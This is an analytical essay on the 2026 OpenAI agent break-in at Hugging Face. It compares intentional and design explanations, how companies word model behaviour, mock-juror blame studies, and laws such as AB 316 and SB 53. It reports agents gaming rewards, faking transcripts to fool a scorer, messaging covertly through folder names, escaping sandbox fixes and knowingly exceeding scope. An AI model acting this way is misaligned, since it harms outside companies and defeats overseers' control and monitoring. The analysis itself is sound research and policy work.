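A Princeton report treats the break-in as a case of "AI model hazards", meaning conventional failures of technical and operational safeguards for which a company can be held accountable. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) is the same team's summary of the argument. The team starts from what managers knew and did, and its timeline covers the 64 days from 26 May to 29 July.

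On that timeline, OpenAI had three warnings before the break-in: the message board in May, the alert on 27 June and the takeover of the server in early July. After the third, it made partial repairs and resumed the tests within two days. OpenAI said the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not yet appreciate that the board existed or why it mattered. But one internal team had seen the board in May, and responders had linked it to ExploitGym in June. An investigator who read only the transcripts would miss this failure to pass on information, because it does not appear in the agents' reasoning.

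The timeline contains one misleading entry. Nguyen and colleagues mention the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages under 27 June, which wrongly suggests that the on-call staff let a board of that size continue. METR counted those agents and messages between 8 and 13 July, on a different board, after OpenAI had erased the earlier one. The staff did see agents communicating without permission and let the run continue, but the entry makes their decision look worse than the evidence supports.

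OpenAI's findings about training strengthen the design account. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned the reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time but had no tool for doing so. It took control of the machine to change the time and again earned the reward. Cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the incident, and in at least one of them, so did probing of out-of-bounds systems.

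The choice of tasks also mattered. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to take part. Someone who knew that training had rewarded forbidden shortcuts, that a fifth of the tasks might be impossible and that some agents could run for days would have had good reason to expect trouble, though not an attack on Hugging Face in particular.

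OpenAI called the incident an outlier that depended on a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. This is hard to accept given OpenAI's own account. The company had trained the model to persist and had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test whose creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. It had also found agents exchanging messages twice before.

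### The two accounts side by side

| | Intentional account | Design account |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | What did the agents want, and what did they believe? | What did OpenAI build, reward and permit, and why did it keep the tests running? |
| Evidence used | Transcripts with the agents' reasoning, and the messages on the board | The record of alerts, repairs and decisions, and OpenAI's review of training |
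| What would have prevented the break-in | Giving the agents no reason to fool a scorer, or agents that kept to limits they recognised | Stopping the tests after a warning, a more secure sandbox, or closer monitoring |
| Remedy proposed | METR: investigate the motives behind serious incidents and how they arose | Nguyen and colleagues: begin with the company's decisions and hold it accountable for its safeguards |

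The two explanations mostly do not compete. The agents' beliefs explain why they went to Hugging Face and kept working after they had the flag, while the company's decisions explain why they were able to go anywhere. OpenAI could have prevented the break-in by leaving the tests off on 7 July, whatever the agents wanted.

Preventing the break-in by changing what the agents believed is less straightforward. If OpenAI had told them that the scorer checked only the flag, they would probably have had little reason to attack Hugging Face. But they might also have submitted flags for tasks they had not solved, which would have given OpenAI a false picture of its models' abilities. A better change would have been to let agents report a task as impossible without penalty. This would require changing the scoring, so both accounts could recommend it.

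The accounts conflict over whether the agents knew what they were doing. Nguyen and colleagues write that a model's outputs do not reflect any independent intent, knowledge or agency, and are simply the result of human processes and decisions. METR found agents noting that they had permission to attack only the target server. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and went on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Even someone who doubts that this is knowledge in the full sense can find it useful to ask whether an agent registered the limit. An agent that didn't needs clearer instructions, but these may do little for one that notes the limit and carries on.

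Before either report came out, two experts disagreed on a similar point in Stokel-Walker (2026), *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, said the agent had not gone rogue, because it did what it was asked to do. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, replied that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to do it. METR later found that the instructions had told agents to use only the intended weakness, which supports Hobbhahn. If we judge the agents' function by what training had rewarded, Woodward has a point, because similar shortcuts had earned rewards before.

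What happened after the repairs of 5 and 6 July is harder to explain without motives. OpenAI removed a shared password and blocked the weaknesses that agents had used, as one would fix a faulty machine. The agents found another way out within about two days. Someone who had asked what the agents were trying to do would have expected this, since they still had impossible tasks and needed outside help. Nguyen and colleagues are right that managers had enough warning to stop, but the warning was serious partly because the agents were pursuing something and would keep looking for a way to get it.

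After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, adding the system prompt and surrounding software from its released products reduced the rate more than a hundredfold. The agents in the break-in had run without either, so the result supports the design account. But the prompt also tells a model to stay within bounds, and someone taking the intentional stance would expect an agent to act differently when told its limits. OpenAI added the prompt and the software together, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

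METR's agreement with OpenAI also limited what outsiders could investigate. It covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, but not how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether the safeguards had worked. This left OpenAI to examine its own design while outsiders examined the agents' motives. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report noted. Nguyen and colleagues warn that investigators who begin with the model's behaviour may end up building the company's defence. Here that danger came mainly from the limits on the inquiry. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR itself proposes that companies log such incidents and that investigators, ideally independent ones, ask what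 "motives" lay behind the worst and how training and deployment produced them.

Such an inquiry still might not reveal who approved the restart on 7 July or what they had been told. The official investigations under way in the United States may be better placed to find out.

### Anthropic's explanation of its own incidents

Anthropic used both kinds of explanation after its own models broke into outside systems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it examined four cases from cybersecurity tests. Its staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

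A design account would need only the misconfiguration. The models could not have reached anyone without the connection, and whoever set up the test was responsible for that connection. Anthropic nevertheless judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

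"Reckless" describes how an agent handles a risk that it has reason to notice, so the judgement depends on what the models had seen and how they interpreted it. A model with no evidence that the supposed simulation was real would have done the same damage without being reckless. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, knew that Hugging Face was a real company and outside their task. Correcting a network setting would have prevented the Anthropic break-ins whether or not the models were reckless, but it would not change how the same model behaves the next time somebody connects it to the internet by mistake. To change that behaviour, Anthropic would have to train its models to take seriously any evidence that a simulation is real, and then test whether they do.

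## Do AI companies speak of their models as agents, and does the wording shift blame?

Anthropic called its own models reckless, a word we usually use for people. In September 2026, Salvaggio argued that this radical intentionalism now dominates how AI companies interpret their models' behaviour, and that they reject the design stance outright. He finds it strange that designers would take this attitude towards a product they are still designing.

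Salvaggio attributes talk of what models want partly to workplace culture. People who study and work among colleagues who talk this way come to find it convincing. Fluent text adds to the effect because readers tend to imagine a speaker behind any language. Salvaggio believes the habit shifts accountability from the designers to the machine.

His advice is milder than his diagnosis. He wants people to keep using both stances, as long as they don't treat a model's replies as evidence that it really believes anything.

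We can check how AI companies describe their models by reading what they publish, but we need an experiment to find out whether their wording changes whom readers blame.

### What the companies write

AI companies use mental words in their documents for different purposes. Many are technical shorthand, as when an engineer says that a program looks for a file. Others attribute a belief or an aim to the model, so that a reader can predict what it would do if circumstances changed. A few are used to make claims about what the model feels or experiences. Anthropic comes close to this in the constitution it uses to train Claude. According to Troy (2026), in *The AI Consciousness Trap with Dr. Anil Seth*, the constitution includes the possibility that the models are conscious.

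The table sorts some wording from Anthropic, OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, and the statement about it that OpenAI (2026) first published on 21 July.

| Wording | Job | What a plainer version would keep or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Agents "compromised" the package server (OpenAI's report) | Shorthand | It loses nothing. The agents' commands gave them control of the server. |
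| An agent "reasoned over an extended period" (OpenAI's report) | Mostly shorthand | It keeps the main point, that the agent wrote a lot of working before it acted. |
| An agent "realized" that it could contact other agents (OpenAI's report) | Prediction | It loses the reason to expect that the agent would leave a note. |
| The models were "hyperfocused" on the test (OpenAI's July statement) | Prediction | It keeps most of the meaning, that they pursued a solution at the expense of other limits. |
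| The models were "reckless" (Anthropic) | Prediction and judgement | It loses the difference between discounting evidence and having none. |
| Claude may be conscious (Anthropic) | Inner life | No plainer version makes the same claim. |

Most of the mental words OpenAI uses for its agents are shorthand or support a prediction. They also appear beside plain statements about what OpenAI had set up. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. OpenAI writes that it did not mean to make the task impossible, and that the agent "reasoned" its way to attacking the package server, one of the few tools it had. The agents that started the message board on that server a few days later did not need to break in, because OpenAI had given them all the same login.

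OpenAI concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Both are the company's job, so OpenAI had not rejected the design stance. Describing the model in mental terms also didn't hide the company's part from reporters. Constantin (2026) put the missed warnings in the headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

The report's choice of grammatical subjects may blur responsibility more than any mental verb. In the account of the attack, the agents exploit, publish and obtain things. OpenAI is mostly the subject when it investigates or repairs. When it failed to act, the sentence is usually about information. Some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and the message board's existence was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible. The sentence about the on-call staff who advised that the test need not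 stop is an exception. None of this wording is anthropomorphic, so a writer could remove every mental word from the report and still leave it unclear who should have known what.

Anthropic's constitution is mixed evidence for Salvaggio's argument. It goes further than anything else in the table in suggesting that a model may have an inner life, though it raises consciousness only as a possibility. But it is also a design document, because Anthropic trains Claude on it. If Claude later talks about its possible experiences, someone taking the design stance can explain this as a result of that training.

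One would also expect an incident report to discuss the company's own systems. Salvaggio's complaint fits public warnings better. Allen (2026), in *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, quotes a memo by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, about "sovereign agents" that will have no human "owner" and may do things that people will one day consider crimes. Ball says they will have no owner because their weights will not be in any one place where a person could pull the plug. But wherever the weights are stored, somebody will still have trained them and let them out, and the word "sovereign" draws attention away from that person. In the same article, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, says that people should run the future, not AI.

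### Whose intent?

Talk of a model's intentions can be used to excuse the model as well as to blame it. A week after OpenAI's statement, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI had not known it was hacking and was just completing a task. It also said OpenAI had already disclosed that the models had no malicious intent. The July statement does not use that phrase, and says only that the models acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". METR later found agents remarking that the attack was out of bounds, so at least some of them had registered what they were doing.

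Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, also said he saw no malicious intent, but he was talking about OpenAI. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement before anyone knew who was behind it. A reader who saw both remarks in the same week could easily take them for one finding, but whether a company meant harm doesn't establish whether its agents knew they were exceeding their limits.

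Retelling a story can also remove people from it. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) examines a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on television and in a newspaper. In Harari's version, GPT-4 could not solve a captcha, the puzzle a website uses to keep out robots. It went to Taskrabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs, and got a worker to solve the puzzle by claiming to have poor eyesight. Harari left out the part played by researchers at the Alignment Research Center, who ran the test. Quanta Magazine calls his story wildly misleading and points to the center's transcripts.

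### The quarrel over "civilizations"

On 29 August 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, an account of the Hugging Face break-in for readers who would not get through two long reports. It described three secret AI civilizations that rose and fell at OpenAI over three months. Patel (2026) cast one coordinating agent as Philip of Macedon and its successor as Alexander the Great. He wrote that other agents became "giddy with excitement" when they found the message board.

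Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex who studies consciousness, replied the next day that the account was dangerously misleading. *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) reprints the core of his reply. Seth thought the language would distract people from OpenAI's lax sandboxing and testing and lead them to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did. He also feared it would encourage calls for AI rights. *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* (Wright, 2026) quotes the economist Christian Catalini, who told readers to look at the financial incentives instead. He argued that researchers at AI companies are in a race, and that anything that slows them down, including security, works against their strongest incentive.

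Seth's list of offending phrases mixes different kinds of wording. "Giddy with excitement" describes inner life, as does Patel's remark that the wait probably felt to the agents like a week of banging their heads against a wall. The agents did write "OH MY GOD!" when they found the board, but someone can predict more such messages without supposing that anything felt excited. These phrases can be removed without losing any useful information. However, Seth also objects to "discovered", which Patel used of an agent that found it could write messages in the names of folders it created on the package server. From that word, the reader learns when the agent's behaviour was likely to change, and why.

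Seth instead describes agents as following their code, the way water flows downhill. This is the strict design stance. But nobody wrote an instruction to hide messages in folder names, and reading the code would not have led anyone to expect such messages.

Patel defended himself in an addendum to the essay. He wrote that if he had met an alien species that behaved this way, he would not have hesitated to call its collective a civilization. He saw no value in avoiding words for intention and motivation when the behaviour was "impossible to make sense of without these concepts". This is a good defence of "assumed" and "wanted", but a weaker one of "giddy", because that word doesn't help explain anything the agents did.

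The charge that Patel excused OpenAI is only partly fair. His essay is famous for taking the intentional stance, but it also gives explanations from the design stance. He wrote that AI training is sloppy, that OpenAI sometimes sets impossible tasks by accident, and that it seems to have been lazy about its scorer. He also said that training had reinforced the agents' use of the message board.

But the story of a secret civilization, which depends on humans being unaware of it, may have led Patel to make a mistake in OpenAI's favour. He wrote that when OpenAI repaired the server in early July, it had not realised that agents were using it to communicate. By OpenAI's own account, however, some of its staff had noticed the message board in May and again in June.

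### Who took which side

In *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (*Nosian Magazine*), Hurley (2026) described the positions people took over the following days. Sriram Krishnan, an investor who has advised the White House on AI, recommended Patel's essay for its timeline but objected that the agents were not civilizations and had no desires. In a post dated 28 August, the day before Patel's essay, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, urged AI safety researchers to drop loaded terms such as "suicide" and "self-sacrificing". The post was a reply to Yudkowsky, who had described the agents as altruistic towards the swarm.

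Henry Shevlin, Google DeepMind's in-house philosopher, warned of the opposite mistake, that people who think of these systems only as tools will imagine them as far more passive and dumb than they are. An OpenAI researcher known online as Roon conceded that human comparisons bring some bad abstractions, but thought that picturing "guys living in computers" would prepare people for the future better than avoiding such pictures at all costs. Altman, in Hurley's paraphrase, found the temptation to use human terms understandable but repeated that the technology is a tool.

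The writer Jon Stokes suggested that company culture explained the split, with Google's staff treating AI as a fairly normal technology and Anthropic's staff anthropomorphising it. Hurley rejects this because colleagues disagree with each other, as Shevlin and Kasirzadeh do at one company and Altman and Roon do at another. Anthropic is a partial exception. Andy Hall, a researcher there, wrote of a hive mind whose members threw "their digital bodies against electric wires" to help the collective. Hurley records no objection from Hall's colleagues, though a magazine article can't be expected to find every dissenter.

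Human-like language is common in the industry, and some of its staff defend it strongly. But neither Roon nor Shevlin says that no other explanation is worth pursuing, which is how Salvaggio defined a radical intentionalist's view. Both argue that avoiding human-like descriptions has drawbacks. Goedecke, who takes their side, compares such language with saying that Amazon "wants" something or is "afraid of" a rival, which people do without supposing that anyone at Amazon has those feelings. The comparison also helps critics, because talk of what a company wants can hide which manager made a decision.

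### Does the wording change whom people blame?

Critics claim that describing AI in human terms causes practical harm. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, argues that words like "hallucination" and "rogue agency" misdirect public concern and derail legal and policy frameworks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research overview, raises a similar concern about self-driving cars. If people talk about the car's poor judgement after a crash, they may overlook the developers and the operator. But the overview says researchers still need controlled studies, and studies over time, to find out how much effect this framing has.

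One early experiment supports the worry. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Ziv Epstein and co-authors examined the sale of an AI-generated portrait at Christie's for about $432,000. They described the AI to some online participants as a tool and to others as an agent. The wording changed how human-like the AI seemed and how participants divided responsibility among the people involved, including the artist and the technology's developers. This is the effect Salvaggio describes, though the experiment concerned an artwork rather than a break-in.

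*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) reports an experiment on trust that found no such overall effect. Nanna Inie, Emily Bender and two co-authors showed 954 people descriptions of invented AI products. Participants who saw human-like wording were no more likely to trust the products than those who saw wording without it. The combination of product type and type of human-like wording seemed to matter more than whether the wording was human-like. The result is notable because it does not help the case of Inie and Bender, who are prominent critics of this vocabulary. It doesn't settle the question of blame, since someone can distrust a machine and still blame it.

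Research on blame has produced mixed results. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) summarises some of it. In one study, people who read about a moral violation by an AI attributed more wrongness to the AI, but no more to the organisation, programmers or users behind it. In another, when a human and an automated driver both made mistakes, people blamed the automated driver less, but a different team found that people blamed automated drivers more in every situation it tested. Respondents in a further study held both developers and users responsible for harm done by machines, but expected developers to pay more.

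### What mock jurors did with the machine's share

Nguyen and Xu's team, most of them at the University of Maryland, tested what happens to the blame that people place on an AI. They recruited 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each judged two of four cases, which involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. The jurors first divided fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

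Of the 190 jurors who passed the attention checks on both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one. Two of them explained the data deletion in ways that resemble the two stances. One gave the AI 65% of the fault because it had deleted important data "without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame the company separately. The other gave the AI 35% but added that it could delete files only if the deployer's parameters allowed it.

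In the first round, three jurors happened to divide the fault for the leaked manuscript the same way, each assigning 15% to the AI. Their second answers show how that 15% could be reassigned.

| Percentage of fault | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| First juror's second answer | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Second juror's second answer | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
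| Third juror's second answer | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

The first juror moved the AI's whole share to the deployer. The second spread it in proportion to the other parties' existing shares, dividing each by 0.85 and rounding. The third cut the deployer's share by 10 points and raised everyone else's, including the victim's.

The Maryland team calls it leakage when the AI's share of the blame reaches the victim or the user. Measured against the first juror's method, leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%), though much of this was proportional spreading. Measured against the second juror's method, it remained in 26 of 95 answers (27%). This stricter figure is more telling, because proportional spreading only removes the AI and keeps the other parties' relative shares the same. Some of the remaining changes may be second thoughts, and there is no way to check because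 everyone learned that the AI could not bear fault and no comparison group simply answered twice.

The results partly support Salvaggio, because when jurors could no longer blame the machine, they often did not reassign its share of the blame to the company. But the results give little support to the idea that believing in machine minds causes the problem. At the end, the jurors rated how far the AI systems they use every day can plan and control themselves, and how far those systems can feel pain and pleasure. Both ratings correlated only weakly with the fault jurors had given the AI (0.12 and 0.11), and both results were compatible with no correlation. Two thirds of the jurors gave the lowest possible rating for pain and pleasure, so many people who blamed a machine evidently did not think it could suffer.

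The researchers also never varied how they described the AI, so the experiment cannot show how wording affects blame. Asking jurors whether the AI system was at fault may have led some of them to consider blaming it.

Other studies from 2026 found people more willing to blame humans. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four studies with a total of 1,801 participants. The researchers varied whether a person's teammate was an AI or another human, then described a morally serious mistake for which it was unclear who was responsible. Participants held the person more responsible when the teammate was an AI, even when they imagined being that person. The researchers attribute the effect to how much autonomy people think each teammate has. If so, language that makes an AI sound more autonomous might weaken the effect, which would support Salvaggio's argument,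 but the studies didn't test changes in language.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) used scenarios about hacking and varied how much freedom the human and the AI each had. In one condition, blame ratings averaged 94 for the human and 25 for the AI. When the human or the AI had a moderate amount of freedom, participants put more blame on whichever one did the hacking. If that pattern holds, OpenAI's agents would attract blame because they did the hacking, regardless of how a journalist worded it.

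Of these experiments, only the ones on art and trust changed the wording. A direct test would give readers two accounts of the Hugging Face break-in with the same facts, one saying that agents wanted to fool a scorer and the other that training had rewarded such behaviour, and ask how much blame OpenAI deserves. Patel's essay and OpenAI's report use different verbs, but comparing them would not isolate the effect of wording, because they also differ about who knew of the message board. That difference alone might reasonably change how much a reader blames OpenAI.

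### Other words for the same machines

Writers who want to avoid the problem can change their vocabulary now, without waiting for the experiment. Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, recommend describing software by its function, making people the ones who act, and avoiding grand metaphors about thought. They offer replacements such as these:

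| Usual wording | Proposed wording |
|---|---|
| artificial intelligence | probabilistic automation |
| chatbot | conversation simulator |
| ChatGPT assisted students | the students used ChatGPT |
| hallucination | undesirable output |
| goal | success condition |
| AI agent | probabilistic, unverified software manipulator |

They admit that some of these are clunky and longer than the originals, but think it is not a bad thing if writers have to stop and consider what a system does. The last one is partly a joke about its acronym, and they invite better ideas.

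The line about students is the best of them because it is as short as the original and puts back the people who acted. The same change would improve OpenAI's report. "Agents used shared credentials" could become "OpenAI gave every agent the same login, and agents used it to exchange messages", which states what the company did as well as what the agents did.

"Undesirable output" is less precise than "hallucination", the term it replaces. It also covers insults and accurate recipes for poison, but a lawyer whose chatbot has cited a non-existent case needs to know that the case was invented. Sinha reasonably objects that "hallucination" suggests the software normally perceives the truth and has suffered a lapse, when it produces true and false sentences by the same operation. "Fabricated citation" would work for the lawyer's case, though it suggests that someone did the fabricating.

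Replacing "goal" with "success condition" can leave an agent's behavior unexplained. In the Hugging Face tests, the success condition was the flag, which many of the agents could already produce, so it does not explain why they kept faking transcripts to get past a check that did not exist. A writer could say that the software kept producing commands suited to a success condition that OpenAI's scorer did not have, but most readers would have to translate that back into "goal" to understand it.

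## Which laws already assume one stance?

A court has to apply the words the legislature enacted, whereas a journalist who dislikes the word "goal" can write "success condition" instead. Someone must eventually decide whether a particular model deceived anyone if the statute covers models that deceive, or how safe the product should have been if it covers defective products. Lawmakers have already chosen between these approaches several times, probably without thinking of it as a choice between stances.

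### Software as a product

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive assumes the design stance more plainly than any other law discussed here. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product and treats the developer as the manufacturer. The EU adopted the directive in October 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that go on the market after that date.

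Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people can rightly expect or that the law requires. Suppose an AI agent deletes a family's photographs while tidying a folder. The owner would have to prove that the agent was defective, that she lost the photographs and that the defect caused the loss, but not what the agent was trying to do. One of the Maryland mock jurors blamed an AI for deleting data without checking first. Under the directive, that failure to check would be evidence against the design, because people can reasonably expect such an agent to ask before deleting anything.

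The owner might still find it impossible to prove a defect in a neural network. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume the defect or the causal link, provided the owner shows it is likely. The directive's preamble also addresses the argument that models are "grown, not built". It states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

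An AI company might still use the argument as a defence, pointing out that nobody can read a model's weights. Unless a member state has removed this option, a manufacturer escapes liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. But researchers have published a great deal about models that exploit their tests, so the defence would be hard to use for that kind of fault.

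The directive would not have helped Hugging Face, even if it had applied in July. Only individual people can claim under it, and most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released.

American courts started further from this position. They traditionally treated software as information or a service, Gervais and Nay explain in *The Phantom Agent*. Strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, was therefore largely unavailable, and a plaintiff had to trace the harm to a specific human error. Gervais and Nay think courts increasingly find this approach incomplete for AI and look instead at product design and foreseeable use, as in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.

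Megan Garcia sued the company behind the Character.AI app after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbot characters on the app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed most of the claims to proceed, including the claim that the app's design was defective. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as the alleged failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

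This distinction would have let a jury consider the app without deciding what a character meant by anything it wrote. The line can be hard to draw, because a character can profess love for a teenager only in words, but the company chose to offer characters that would do so. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or had caused the death. The claim survived a motion to dismiss, but other courts are free to disagree with that ruling.

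### Autonomy as an excuse

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". This rule, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, is better known by its bill number, AB 316, and has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers the company that trains a model, a business that adapts it and a user who gives it a task.

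The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), which legislative staff prepared before the vote, mentions one attempt at this defence. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could fly to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt $812.02. California barred the defence even though the staff knew of no defendant who had succeeded with it.

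AB 316 does not make anyone newly liable. A plaintiff still has to prove an ordinary case, usually that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology industry group, nevertheless feared that courts would exclude all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The final text addresses this by allowing evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". A company can therefore still try to assign a share of the fault to the user, though not to its AI.

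The intentional stance matters in these cases when the parties dispute whether the harm was foreseeable. Suppose agents like OpenAI's break into a company and leak a customer's data, and the customer sues the developer. The developer could not plead that its agents had acted on their own, but it could argue that nobody would have expected them to attack another company to find out how a scorer worked. The customer might answer with earlier transcripts in which agents looked for ways to fool a scorer, or with a record of poor security. AB 316 allows both kinds of evidence. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's own suit cites poor security in calling the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable".

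Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote AB 316, also uses mental language. In her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), she refers to cases where AI "has coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide". Coaxing somebody means trying to get them to do something, so she was taking the intentional stance towards the chatbots while holding their developers responsible for the result.

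### Denying that an AI is a person

Several US states have already ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022 and Utah in 2024, in laws that also exclude animals and inanimate objects. Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced by Representative Thaddeus Claggett in 2025, would go further by declaring AI systems nonsentient, barring them from marrying, owning property or managing a company, and leaving people and companies responsible for harm the systems cause. The European Parliament had suggested the opposite in 2017, a legal status for "electronic persons".

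A plaintiff does not have to prove anything under a rule that denies AI legal personhood. In practice, the rule means nobody can sue an AI or collect damages from it, so a claim has to name a person or a company. But the rule alone does not settle which person or company should pay, or what they did wrong.

These laws are compatible with both the design stance and the intentional stance. A dog is not a legal person either, yet courts have long treated dogs as having inclinations, asking whether an owner knew that a dog was inclined to bite, while holding the owner liable. Declaring that AI is not sentient does not rule out the intentional stance either, since Dennett's version makes no claim about inner experience.

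Denying AI systems personhood does not keep them out of positions of power. Gervais and Nay note that in several US states an AI system can lawfully operate a limited liability company, which is a legal person, without continuous human oversight. The Ohio bill's ban on AI systems managing companies targets such arrangements, which denying personhood alone might not prevent.

### A model that deceives its developer

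Mental vocabulary is more prominent in the laws on frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose systems. California's governor approved the first of these laws, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, in September 2025. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

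- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

A developer must report any "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. These incidents include a model using "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", but only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

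California's SB 53 describes the model with verbs a prosecutor might use about a defendant, but wherever the act creates a duty, the subject of "shall" is a developer or a public body. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, assess the risks of using their models internally, and send the state summaries of those assessments. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

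To win such a case, the attorney general would usually have to prove facts about documents. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control. Testing this allegation means comparing what the company promised to publish with what it published, which requires no theory of machine belief. The act also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, which refers to the company's good faith, not the model's.

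Deception matters mainly when someone has to decide whether an incident was reportable. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state considered the Hugging Face break-in below SB 53's reporting threshold. Of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident, two require death or bodily injury and a third requires harm on the scale of a catastrophe, which leaves the fourth, deception. The agents' faked transcripts look very much like a deceptive technique, and the exception for evaluations would not obviously cover them, since ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception.

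The other conditions are harder to meet. A scorer may not count as "controls or monitoring", and someone would have to show that faking transcripts materially increased the risk of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Given the act's wording, "deceptive" was probably not the main obstacle. A legislature that wanted to cover such break-ins could lower the threshold for harm without changing the mental vocabulary.

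Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho's outlet that Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted SB 1047, an earlier and broader bill that Newsom vetoed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the month after the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53.

### What New York rewrote

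New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes. She signed the legislature's amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The first version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined AI as a system that works towards "human-defined objectives". The amended version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's definition, which refers to "explicit or implicit objectives" without specifying whose they are. The first wording fits the coin-collecting program badly, because no human had defined running to the right as its objective. The second can cover objectives a model has learned as well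 as those its makers intended. AB 316 bars the autonomy defence, but it too uses this definition, which describes AI as having objectives and making inferences.

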